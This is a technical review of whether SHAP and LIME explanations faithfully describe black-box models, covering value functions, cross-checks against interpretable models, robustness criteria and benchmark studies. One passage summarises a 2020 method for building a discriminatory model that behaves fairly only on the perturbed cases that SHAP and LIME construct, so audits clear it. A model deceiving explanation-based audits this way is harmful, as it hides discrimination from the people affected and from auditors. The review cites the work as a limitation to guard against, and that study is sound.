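Suppose a lender records each applicant's salary twice, once from the application form ($x_1$) and once from payroll records ($x_2$), and the two always match. One model computes $2x_1$ and another computes $x_1 + x_2$. Their outputs never differ on the data, so no test of accuracy on the lender's records can separate them. For an applicant whose salary is 3 units above average, the attributions are:

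| | Form | Payroll |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$, interventional | 6 | 0 |
| $x_1 + x_2$, interventional | 3 | 3 |
| Either model, conditional | 3 | 3 |

The model $2x_1$ ignores the payroll figure, so interventional SHAP assigns it zero. Under the conditional value function, each salary figure determines the other, so whichever comes first receives the full 6. Averaging over both orders gives each figure 3, even for $2x_1$.

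Both interventional explanations are correct. The two models would give different scores if a payroll error made the two figures differ, and the attributions reflect that. But the figures have never differed, so the lender may reasonably wonder whether this matters.

Exact duplicates are rare, but close ones cause the same problem. In an example from Miroshnikov and colleagues, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two measurements of one quantity, each with a small independent error. If the quantity is typically about 1 and the errors about 0.01, adding $10(x_1 - x_2)$ to any linear model changes its predictions by only about 0.14, because the two added terms nearly cancel. The interventional attributions, however, change by $10x_1$ for one measurement and $-10x_2$ for the other. Both models are linear, so this disagreement can arise even between two interpretable models. If the coefficient 10 is increased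 at a suitable rate as the measurement error shrinks, the predictions converge while the gap between the attributions grows without limit.

Penalising large coefficients makes such an extreme model unlikely, but the penalty still affects how credit is divided among correlated inputs. In the simulated drug-response experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced their sparse linear model with an elastic net, a linear model whose penalty tends to keep correlated inputs together. Interventional SHAP then spread credit across correlated genes because the elastic net had spread weight across them. A black box and an interpretable model usually come from training procedures that treat correlated inputs differently, so some disagreement over those inputs is expected.

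### Choosing between the value functions

The conditional value function removes this disagreement, but it creates a problem for the control. Bordt and von Luxburg take the additive model $x_1 + x_2$ with two standardised normal inputs whose correlation is ρ, and show that the conditional attribution of $x_1$ is

$$\phi_1 = \left(1+\frac{\rho}{2}\right)x_1 - \frac{\rho}{2}x_2$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and inputs of 1 and 2, the conditional attributions are 0.6 and 2.4, while the model's own contributions are 1 and 2. A correct program would therefore fail the control only because the attributions and the model's contributions are defined differently. The example also weakens Enouen and Liu's test, because conditional SHAP can mix the terms of an additive model even when that model fits perfectly.

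Sarpong and Commey summarise a long dispute over which value function to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional one for almost every purpose, because they think the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one in risk management. They object that the interventional one runs the model on implausible combinations of inputs and can give very large attributions to highly correlated inputs, as happened with the two measurements. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a "catch-22" because the conditional option requires a further model of how the inputs relate, while the interventional option tests the black box on data unlike its training data. Conditional values are also much harder to estimate, according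 to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022).

The interventional value function seems the better default for cross-checking faithfulness because it passes the control on additive models and gives no credit to inputs that the black box ignores. However, when inputs are correlated, it may produce very different attributions for two models that behave alike on every real applicant.

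### Regions where explanations agree

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, January 2026) examines the related question of why different explanation methods disagree about a single model. When the methods explain the same kind of thing, such as individual predictions or overall importance, they can disagree only because of how they fill in unknown inputs (masking) or how they credit interactions. Some methods ignore an input's interactions, some count them in full, and SHAP gives the input a share of them.

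The toy model is $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, where $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_4$ varies around $x_3$. A method that counts only the effect of $x_1$ on its own gives it zero, because that effect averages to zero over $x_2$. A method that counts interactions in full gives it $3x_1x_2$. Among cases with $x_2 = 1$, the model becomes $3x_1 + x_3 + 2x_4$, and both methods give $3x_1$. The correlation between $x_3$ and $x_4$ causes a similar disagreement over $x_4$. The conditional value function gives $x_4$ extra credit for the information it carries about $x_3$, and the interventional one does not. Among cases with $x_3 = 1$, $x_4$ adds no information about $x_3$, so the two agree.

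GRANITE searches for such regions automatically. It builds a decision tree using splits that reduce the disagreement between two chosen explanations, rather than splits that improve predictions, as an ordinary tree does. It tries many splits, keeps the best one, and repeats the process inside each new region until it reaches a set depth or too few cases remain. It then removes any splits that reduced the disagreement too little.

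Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bike rentals, using boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest as the black boxes. They learned the regions on training data and measured the disagreement on test data. The table gives the disagreement left after one, two and three levels of splits, as a percentage of the disagreement without any splits. Each range covers the three models.

| Source of disagreement | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
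|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, individual predictions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Interactions, overall importance | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Masking, individual predictions | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Masking, overall importance | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

Three levels produce at most eight regions, so these are large reductions for little extra complexity. However, bike rentals suit the method well. Demand peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so a single split removes much of the interaction. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth changes may require many more regions, which would be harder to read. Memory use also grows with the square of the number of cases used to estimate the explanations.

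GRANITE compares explanations of one model, and its regions don't automatically make two models' attributions agree. Suppose $x_2$ in the earlier interaction example can only be −1 or 1. The black box is then $3x_1 + 1$ when $x_2 = 1$ and $-x_1 - 1$ when $x_2 = -1$. An additive model fitted to all the data still has a slope of 1 in both regions, so it disagrees with the black box in both. If the analyst fits a separate straight line in each region, the lines reproduce the black box exactly and the attributions match. In a cross-check, regions are therefore most useful for showing where the interpretable model needs separate terms.

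### When agreement is guaranteed

All the explanations in the worked examples were exact, so a disagreement does not prove that either explanation is unfaithful. If the SHAP values are exact and the choices match, it does prove that the two models are different functions. Agreement, in turn, is guaranteed under a few conditions:

- **The models match on every case that SHAP constructs.** Interventional SHAP mixes one applicant's inputs with another's, so matching on real applicants is not enough. If the two outputs never differ by more than ε on the real and mixed cases, every value of v differs by at most ε and every attribution by at most 2ε. An analyst can check this directly by running both models on the mixed cases.
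- **The models match on the real data, and the value function is conditional.** Identical predictions then give identical attributions, and by Miroshnikov and colleagues' bound, similar predictions give similar attributions on average.
- **The models match on the real data, and the analyst explains independent groups of inputs.** Miroshnikov and colleagues show that if SHAP treats each group of correlated inputs as a single player, and the groups are independent of each other, the two value functions coincide. In the salary example, both models give the pair of salary figures a total of 6.

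The converse of these guarantees does not hold, because models with matching attributions can still behave differently. In the interaction example, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the black box and the additive model both output 1, and both have attributions of 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. But if $x_2$ increases slightly, the black box's output rises three times as fast as the additive model's.

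## When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between two attributions might make it more likely that they are faithful, but it does not prove that either one is. Scientists often trust a result more when several methods produce it, and philosophers have worked out some of the conditions that justify this. Most of these conditions concern whether the methods could all fail in the same way.

### The case for convergence

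The best-known version of the idea comes from ecology. Every mathematical model of a population makes simplifying assumptions, so a surprising result might come from those assumptions rather than the biology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that a result is robust if the different models produce similar results.

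Levins also described a case in which agreement between models was misleading. The standard equation for population growth and a model of predators and prey both implied that species with a higher growth rate have smaller average populations. In both models, a higher growth rate also made an overcrowded population crash faster, an unintended effect that may not occur in nature. Adding one term for outside predation to the growth equation could reverse the result. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* stresses that Levins never offered robustness as a guarantee of truth. The philosopher William Wimsatt, who later extended the idea from models to measurements and experiments, also warned that apparently separate methods may share a hidden error.

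Psychologists have a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which they cannot observe directly. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two requirements for a psychological test. Different methods of measuring one trait should give similar results (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should give different results (discriminant validity). If a questionnaire's anxiety scores agree with friends' ratings of anxiety, but agree just as closely with the same questionnaire's intelligence scores, the scores may mostly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

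In *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, Kuorikoski and Marchionni treat using several independent sources as reasoning from data back to whatever produced the data. A second source helps because it controls for the likely errors of the first. In *Evidential Variety and Mixed-Methods Research in Social Science* (2023), they argue that variety of evidence matters, not variety of data or methods, so counting methods is no use.

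The cross-check partly meets this standard, because an additive model's own contributions avoid two possible sources of error in SHAP, sampling and the way it fills in unknown inputs. But triangulation also needs two routes to the same thing, and these are explanations of two different models trained on the same data. If boosted trees and an additive model both give late payments the most weight, that is a robust finding about borrowers, but much weaker evidence about how the boosted trees score them.

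Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, come to a similar view. They reviewed 362 publications and sorted the tests of explanations into 41 groups. The tests in one group involve training more black boxes on the same data and comparing the explanations, to find out whether an explanation reflects general patterns or the quirks of one model. They list this as a test of plausibility, not faithfulness. They note that different models may learn different but equally valid reasons, so "high or low agreement does not always reflect explanation quality".

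### How far agreement should move a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change a belief. Let F mean that the black box's explanation is faithful and A that it agrees with the interpretable model's. If the analyst starts out undecided, with a probability of 0.5 for F, the rule reduces to

$$P(F \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid F)}{P(A \mid F) + P(A \mid \text{not } F)}$$

Everything therefore depends on how often faithful and unfaithful explanations would each agree with the interpretable model. The table uses assumed values for both:

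| Situation | Agreement if faithful | Agreement if unfaithful | Belief after agreement | Belief after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Shared errors | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Different model classes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Both problems | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In the favourable case, agreement is 3.5 times as likely when the explanation is faithful as when it is unfaithful, so it raises the belief that the explanation is faithful from 0.5 to 0.78. With shared errors, agreement barely changes that belief, because an unfaithful explanation often agrees anyway. It might put late payments first because almost any list of credit risks would, or because the post-hoc method favours strong patterns in the data.

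Different model classes cause the opposite problem, because a faithful explanation of a black box that uses interactions may not match an additive model. This weakens disagreement as evidence more than it weakens agreement. Disagreement lowers belief in the explanation to 0.27 in the favourable case but only to 0.43 here, so an analyst should be slow to reject an explanation because a simpler model gives a different one.

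If both problems occur together, agreement is evidence against faithfulness. Suppose a black box relies on a shortcut that the additive model never learned, and the post-hoc method tends to report the usual risk factors. A faithful explanation would show the shortcut and disagree with the additive model, while an unfaithful one that listed the usual risk factors would agree with it.

The 0.7 itself combines two questions: whether the models work alike, and whether faithful explanations then match. Suppose faithful explanations agree 90% of the time when the models work alike and 10% of the time when they don't. If the models work alike with probability s,

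$$P(A \mid F) = 0.9s + 0.1(1-s)$$

Setting s to 0.75 gives 0.7, and setting it to 0.375 gives 0.4. If the analyst has already confirmed that the two models' outputs match closely, including on the altered cases that SHAP constructs, s is close to 1. With the 0.2 unchanged, agreement raises the belief to 0.82 and disagreement lowers it to 0.11. Comparing the models' outputs first therefore makes comparing their explanations much more informative, especially when the explanations disagree. For other pairs of models, measured rates of agreement between model classes would be a better guide to s than guesses like these.

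### Adding more models

Agreement with a second interpretable model, such as a logistic regression, probably adds less evidence than the first agreement did. A logistic regression trained on the same loans will usually find the same strong patterns as the additive model, so once the first comparison has come out well, the second probably will too, whether or not the explanation is faithful. The factor of 3.5 would apply twice, raising the belief to 0.92, only if the two agreements were independent.

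This fits what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, the claim that, other things equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly (Claveau and Grenier, 2019, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*). Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions to it in a model where a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random.

Suppose a source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source says "yes" 20% of the time whatever the truth is. The hypothesis starts at 0.5, and the analyst receives two yeses. The right conclusion depends on where they came from:

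| Source of the two yeses | Probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Two independent sources | 0.84 |
| One source asked twice, random errors | 0.88 |
| One source asked twice, fixed bias | 0.69 |

In the random case, asking one source twice gives stronger evidence than asking two sources once each. A source that guesses would rarely say yes both times, so two yeses are evidence that the source is reliable. In general, two independent sources are better only if 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is less than 1, where r is the chance that a source is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one says yes. Here the expression is 1.28, so asking one source twice is better.

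Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the assumption that unreliable sources guess. If they have a systematic bias instead, the thesis holds again, because a source that always answers yes or always answers no will repeat its first answer. A second yes from the same source therefore leaves the probability unchanged, as the last row of the table shows.

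Attribution methods make both random and fixed errors. Sampling noise in Kernel SHAP is random, so repeating the run with a new seed is useful. The choice of value function introduces a fixed bias that repeating the run doesn't remove. Most of the errors that matter in a cross-check are fixed, so Claveau's version of the model fits cross-checking better, and varied evidence is worth having.

Philosophers still disagree about how far the thesis extends. Claveau also suggested that making sources gradually more independent can weaken the confirmation they provide, but Landes argues in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (2020) that the measure of independence behind this result is inconsistent. Claveau and Grenier found that the thesis can fail whatever the probability that the sources are unreliable, and they regard it as at best a rule of thumb.

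### Two criteria for robust explanations

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) apply robustness directly to explanations of black boxes. They propose two criteria, each with a convergent and a discriminant half, like Campbell and Fiske's requirements.

The first, explanatory robustness, concerns different methods. Write X(f) for one method's explanation of model f and X̂(f) for another's. Let d be the distance between two explanations, D the distance between two models, and φ a conversion that puts the second method's output into the form of the first. The criterion requires

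$$d\bigl(X(f),\,\phi(\hat X(f))\bigr) < \varepsilon$$

$$D(f,f') > \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(f),\,\phi(\hat X(f'))\bigr) > \eta$$

The first line requires two methods to agree about one model. The second requires their explanations to differ when the models differ, because methods that agree regardless of the model are agreeing for the wrong reasons. The tolerances ε, γ and η depend on the context.

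The second criterion, explanation method robustness, applies to each method separately:

$$D(f,f') < \alpha \;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(f),\,X(f')\bigr) < \delta$$

$$D(f,f') > \beta \;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(f),\,X(f')\bigr) > \theta$$

An explanation method should give similar explanations for similar models and different explanations for different ones. Schuster and Boge think a method should pass this test before anyone compares it with others. They also offer a weaker version, in which different models may share an explanation, but only rarely.

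Several popular kinds of saliency map, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network, look very similar for a trained network and for one with random weights. Two such methods could therefore agree closely about a trained network even if neither described anything the network had learned.

Schuster and Boge call the criteria necessary for trustworthy explanations but not sufficient. For example, two methods could both compute the correct contributions and then reverse every sign. They would agree with each other and respond properly to differences between models, so they would pass every test, but all their explanations would be wrong. Schuster and Boge ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that existing studies show only that failing the criteria damages credibility. How well passing them predicts a correct explanation could be tested on models whose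 correct explanations are known.

Whether the criteria are necessary depends on how the analyst measures the distance between models. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing the models' outputs. In the duplicated-salary example, the models $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ have identical outputs on every real applicant, so the distance between them is zero. Interventional SHAP correctly gives them different attributions, and it would fail the second criterion for doing so. The problem disappears if the distance also covers cases in which the two salary figures differ, and Schuster and Boge do allow for more sophisticated distances.

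The second half of explanatory robustness is the most important formula for the cross-check. It is the only one that compares one method's explanation of a model with another method's explanation of a different model, and it requires the two explanations to disagree if the models are far apart. An analyst should therefore be suspicious if the explanations of a black box and an additive model agree when the models make quite different predictions.

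A lender could test this by shuffling the credit scores among applicants and training a new black box on the altered records. If SHAP's explanation of the new model still agrees with the original additive model's list, the measure of agreement is too insensitive to detect the change. A quicker test is to rank the inputs by their correlation with default. If that ranking, which doesn't depend on any model, matches the additive model's list as well as SHAP's does, the original match provided almost no evidence about the black box.

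### The sceptics' case

The catalogue from DFKI attributes the warning about shared biases to Kumar and colleagues. Their *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes flaws that checking one method against another would miss, though it does not discuss such checks. For example, if a model multiplies three independent inputs, each with an average of zero, the expected output is zero until all three values are known, so SHAP gives each input a third of the result. For inputs of 1, 2 and 10, each gets 6.67. Every exact Shapley method gives the same answer under either value function, and Kumar and colleagues consider it uninformative.

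Deliberate deception is a more serious case. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to build a model that discriminates against real people but behaves fairly on the unrealistic altered cases that Kernel SHAP constructs, so the explanation makes the model look fair. The same trick works on LIME, which also relies on altered cases, so the two methods can agree on a false explanation.

The cross-check has an advantage over comparing LIME with SHAP, because an additive model's contributions do not depend on altered cases. But it would not necessarily expose this deception. An additive model of loan repayment that was not designed to mislead would probably rely mainly on income and credit history. The explanation of the black box would agree with the additive model because it falsely gives the same main reasons.

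Researchers who study language models have already argued at length about agreement between explanations. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace asked whether attention scores explain a network's predictions. They ranked the words of a text by attention and compared the ranking with those from two simple attribution methods, one of which removes a single word at a time. The rankings correlated weakly, and Jain and Wallace concluded that attention is not explanation. Other researchers then modified attention to correlate better with established methods, and presented this as a gain in faithfulness.

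Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested whether the established methods agree with one another. They applied LIME, two methods based on gradients (the output's sensitivity to small changes in the input) and a SHAP variant of each to 500 cases from each of five datasets. Two of the datasets asked for the sentiment of film reviews, and the other three for the relation between two sentences. The models were an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. The table gives average Kendall rank correlations, leaving out comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant:

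| Comparison | Both models | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods with each other | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with attribution methods | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the attribution methods slightly better than those methods agreed with one another, so rejecting attention for weak correlation would mean rejecting them too. Agreement also depended heavily on the model. On one set of film reviews, the two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.87 on the LSTM and 0.05 on DistilBERT, which was the more accurate model on all five datasets. Good agreement on a simple model therefore doesn't reliably predict good agreement on a complex one.

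Neely and colleagues advise researchers to stop grading methods by agreement unless they have a correct importance ranking to compare with. They argue that a ranking describes only a small part of what a model does, so several rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together reveal that one sentence contradicts another, there may be no fact about which word matters more. Methods that rank the two words differently would then look unreliable for no good reason.

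This is a strong objection to using agreement as a grade, but agreement could still be evidence. Low average agreement means that matches are rare. A match would still be informative if faithful explanations matched more often than unfaithful ones. These experiments cannot settle whether they do, because nobody knew which explanations were faithful.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter, who criticised Jain and Wallace's approach, tested attention more directly by replacing a network's learned attention with equal weights for every word and checking whether accuracy fell. When Neely and colleagues did the same with their LSTM, accuracy on the longer film reviews was 87.4% with equal weights and 87.2% with learned ones. Learned attention evidently contributed almost nothing to accuracy on those reviews. Correlating attention with another method could not have shown this.

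### Do direct tests do better?

Neely and colleagues recommend running diagnostic tests on each explanation method instead of checking whether the methods agree. Tests that delete or alter the top-ranked inputs have a clear advantage over the cross-check because they run the model being explained. However, the results of these tests also conflict with one another.

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, started from the correct contributions of a logistic regression and spoiled them by shuffling a growing share of the explanations among cases. A good metric should get steadily worse as the share grows. They tested three:

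- **Ablation** alters inputs in order of importance and measures the loss of accuracy. It was the only metric that tracked the damage correctly.
- **Prediction gap** measures how far small random changes to the top k inputs move the prediction. It did not fall steadily.
- **Bottleneck distance** compares the overall shape of each set of explanations with the shapes of all the others and prefers the one closest to the rest. It barely reacted until half of the explanations were in the wrong place.

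On real datasets, the metrics ranked the explanations in largely different orders. The prediction gap's rankings also depended on its settings. For a spam filter, three different explanations ranked first as k increased, and with one kind of random change, a set of random numbers scored better than one of the real explanations.

Bottleneck distance measures agreement, and Barr and colleagues identify a weakness that applies to any such measure. If most of the candidates are poor, the one closest to the rest will probably be poor as well. If there are only two candidates, the distance is the same for both, so it cannot show which is better. Likewise, when a cross-check finds that two explanations disagree, the disagreement cannot show which is better.

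Metrics can also miss a problem. In *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), a simple gradient method strongly favoured words in certain positions. On one dataset its bias score was 0.53, while five other methods scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Its sufficiency, which measures how much the model's score falls when only the top-ranked words remain, was 0.00. That would normally indicate a faithful explanation, but other methods also scored 0.00, so sufficiency could not be used to distinguish the biased method from them.

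Shanklin and colleagues (2026) explain much of the conflict by arguing that the metrics test different claims. In their example, a model with four inputs gives a score of 20, and three explanations compete:

| Attributions | Error in predicting the effect of each input alone (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two inputs remain (lower is better) | Score lost when the top two inputs are removed (higher is better) |
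|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one of the three tests. The calculations are exact, so measurement error cannot explain why the tests disagree. If the tests were imperfect measures of a single quantity, researchers could follow Campbell and Fiske and look for the ones that converge. Shanklin and colleagues think the tests measure different quantities, because a list of numbers can be read as a prediction of individual effects, as a claim about which inputs are enough for the result, or as a claim about which inputs the result depends on.

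In their credit example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 evenly, giving each feature 2, so a refusal notice with room for two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by the full 4, more than correcting either delinquency or inquiries. The notice matches SHAP's division of the score, but it is poor advice for someone whose credit use the lender has recorded wrongly.

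*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes another standard, under which a good explanation identifies the inputs that best predict the model's outputs. This standard avoids unrealistic cases, but an explanation that meets it shows only that the inputs predict the output, not that the model uses them. In the salary example, the payroll figure predicts the output of $2x_1$ perfectly even though the model ignores it, so an explanation that credited the payroll figure could pass.

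An analyst therefore has to decide what the explanation means before choosing a test. A direct test is then usually better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with another model, but it may not be independent of the explanation. Ablation and SHAP both run the black box on altered cases. If both replace the removed values with values from random applicants, the same unrealistic combinations can distort both results. Using values from similar applicants in the ablation test would make it a more independent check.

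## Experiments on models whose correct explanation is known

Tests that delete or alter inputs run the black box, but they have no correct explanation to compare the result with. An interpretable model provides one, because researchers can read the true contributions directly from it. They run the post-hoc method on that model and measure how far the method's explanation differs from the true contributions. These experiments repeat the control step of the cross-check over many models, but they give no direct information about any black box.

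*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Rahnama, 2023) argues that most other tests cannot separate a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. Suppose an image network recognises a bird, and LIME correctly highlights the bird's body. A tester blanks out those pixels, and the network still answers "bird". The tester blames LIME, though the network may be unreliable on pictures with missing pixels. With a logistic regression, the tester doesn't need to blank anything out, because the formula gives each feature's contribution.

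### Early tests

Ribeiro and colleagues used this design when they introduced LIME. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on two text datasets, about books and DVDs, and allowed each model to use at most ten features for any prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of the features the models used. A rival method that changed one feature at a time did much worse on the trees than on the regressions, because a single change often left a tree's prediction unchanged.

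*Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) reports less favorable results for LIME. It compares LIME and SHAP with the true contributions in a logistic regression on medical text. SHAP's list of words matched the regression's with two exceptions, while LIME's list shared only two words with the regression's. Results for an explainable boosting machine were similar.

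Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, tested LIME and their own method on shallow decision trees. A tree sends each case down a path of yes-or-no questions, so they took the inputs on that path as the correct explanation. They then counted how many of these inputs appeared in the top half of the attribution list:

| Dataset | LIME | Their method |
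|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Heart disease | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Lahiri and Edakunni describe these scores as high, but a random ranking would put half of the correct inputs in the top half on average, so 0.72 is only 0.22 above chance. The test also ignores the size and sign of each attribution, so an explanation could rank all the correct inputs in the top half, give them all the wrong sign and still score 1.

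### Two thousand synthetic models

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, measured the amounts as well. They generated 2,000 formulas with between 2 and 1,024 inputs, varying the number of unused inputs, the number of interactions and how many inputs each interaction involved. A simple invented formula shows the difficulty with interactions:

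$$F(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_3^2$$

The middle term belongs to $x_1$ and $x_2$ jointly, but LIME and SHAP give one number per input, so the two lists don't line up. Carmichael and Scheirer solve this with an algorithm called MatchEffects:

1. Draw a link between each term of the model and each term of the explanation that shares an input with it.
2. Collect everything that is linked, directly or through other terms, into one group.
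3. Within each group, add up the model's true contributions and the explanation's contributions, and compare the two totals.

In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ form one group, and the test compares the sum of their attributions with $x_1 + x_1x_2$. It separately compares the attribution of $x_3$ with $x_3^2$.

Errors grew for every method as the formulas gained inputs and interactions, but SHAP remained the most accurate. Some methods could not explain some formulas because they fed them invalid values or ran out of time or memory. SHAP explained 91% of the formulas and LIME only 39%. LIME appeared to improve as the number of inputs rose only because the large formulas it managed to explain were the simpler ones.

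Carmichael and Scheirer then used real data to train additive models and additive neural networks, which replace each curve with a small network. Some terms in both kinds of model involved more than one input. The table gives the average cosine distance between the true and estimated contributions. The distance is 0 when the two sets of contributions have the same proportions, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are exactly opposed.

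| Dataset | Model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Additive model | 0.001 | 0.709 |
| Boston house prices | Additive network | 0.001 | 0.182 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Additive model | 0.000 | 0.781 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Additive network | 0.001 | 0.062 |
| FICO (home-equity credit) | Additive model | 0.003 | 0.949 |
| FICO (home-equity credit) | Additive network | 0.001 | 0.193 |
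| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Small image network | 0.049 | 0.253 |

One input in the Boston data is derived from the proportion of Black residents in each town, and the network's price estimates depended on it. SHAP traced that dependence with an error of 0.129, measured against the normal spread of the input's contributions. LIME had an error of 3.04 and captured only the average contribution. A third method, MAPLE, missed the effect altogether. An auditor who used LIME or MAPLE to look for racial bias could have cleared the model.

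The recovery theorem for additive models predicts SHAP's near-perfect scores. MatchEffects forms its groups so that no term of the model spans two groups. Within each group, exact interventional SHAP values always add up to the group's output minus its average, however strongly the inputs interact. Exact values would therefore score perfectly on the whole test, so SHAP's errors on the harder formulas must come from approximation. Carmichael and Scheirer used Kernel SHAP and summarised the reference data with 100 cluster centres.

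Because the test only compares totals, it cannot detect a strange division of credit inside a group. If a model has one term that uses every input, there is only one group, and any explanation with the right total passes. Carmichael and Scheirer recognized this problem and report a score for how well the groups matched, where 1 is a perfect one-to-one match. LIME and SHAP scored about 0.98 on the Boston data, 0.66 on the FICO data and 0.50 on the digits.

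A version of SHAP that uses the conditional value function did worse than ordinary SHAP, with errors of 0.111 and 0.209 on the two Boston models. Carmichael and Scheirer found this surprising. But when inputs are correlated, conditional attributions mix an additive model's terms even if calculated exactly, so part of the measured error comes from scoring the method against a quantity it isn't meant to compute.

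### What counts as the correct answer

Even for a logistic regression, researchers disagree about which numbers are the true contributions. For example, a hypothetical applicant wants a loan of $24,000, has made one late payment and has held an account for 15 years. The averages are $14,000, 0.9 late payments and 14 years.

| Input | Coefficient | Coefficient × value | Coefficient × gap from average |
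|---|---|---|---|
| Loan size (thousands) | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Late payments | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Account age (years) | −0.1 | −1.5 | −0.1 |

Each column has a different input at the top. The last column gives the exact interventional SHAP values. A tester who treated the coefficients as the correct explanation would find a rank correlation of −1 and conclude that SHAP had failed completely, although its values were correct. The coefficients also depend on units, so recording the loan in dollars would divide its coefficient by a thousand.

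Carmichael and Scheirer criticise earlier studies for treating coefficients as the correct explanation for both LIME and SHAP. They instead convert both methods' outputs to the same scale, each coefficient multiplied by the input's value. For SHAP, they add back the average contribution. For LIME, they undo its rescaling of the inputs and multiply each coefficient by that value.

That test is fair to LIME on a linear model but doubtful on a curved one. Suppose one term of an additive model is $x^2$ and the case has x = 2, so the term contributes 4. A perfect local line has the curve's slope at that point, which is also 4, and multiplying this coefficient by the value of x gives 8. The missing −4 is in the line's intercept. LIME would fail the test despite getting the slope right, which may account for part of its large errors on the additive models.

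A 2023 experiment on 14 tabular datasets ran into the same difficulty from the other side. It covered 35 interpretable models: decision trees, logistic and linear regressions, and naive Bayes classifiers, which score each input separately by how typical its value is of each class. For regressions, the answer key was the inputs with the largest coefficients. For trees, it was the inputs on the decision path, and for naive Bayes it was the inputs whose values best separated the classes. The experimenters averaged five explanations of each case and measured precision, the share of an explanation's top inputs that were also in the key. These are four of the more lopsided results:

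| Model | Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Adult income | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Linear regression | Student results | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Naive Bayes | COMPAS | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| Decision tree | Mushrooms | 0.47 | 0.94 |

SHAP's precision on trees was at least 0.92 on all 14 datasets, but it scored very low on some linear models, even though they are the easiest case for it. The experiment used Linear SHAP, which computes the values in the last column of the loan table. The experimenters acknowledge that these values measure something other than a coefficient's importance, so the score of 0.08 reflects which explanation was counted as correct. LIME's failures on naive Bayes are harder to excuse. The experimenters attribute them to fitting straight lines to curved relationships, and LIME did better where most inputs were categories.

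The experiment also tested two methods that use probabilities in other ways. LINDA-BN fits a network of conditional probabilities near the case, and ACV searches for small sets of inputs that are enough to secure the prediction. Both ranked inputs poorly, but neither was designed to produce feature attributions. Recall, the share of the key's inputs that an explanation included, was often low even for SHAP on trees. This is partly an artefact, because a path can contain many inputs, but the experimenters kept only attributions in the top 5% of their range.

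*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) uses the middle column of the loan table as the key for logistic regression and a similar sum for naive Bayes. Across 20 datasets, the rank correlation between this key and LIME or SHAP was sometimes small or negative. LIME was the most accurate method by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, but a method that randomly replaces one input at a time beat both LIME and SHAP by rank correlation. Rescaling the data strongly affected the results, especially for logistic regression. One likely reason is that standardising the inputs sets every average to zero, which makes the last two columns identical.

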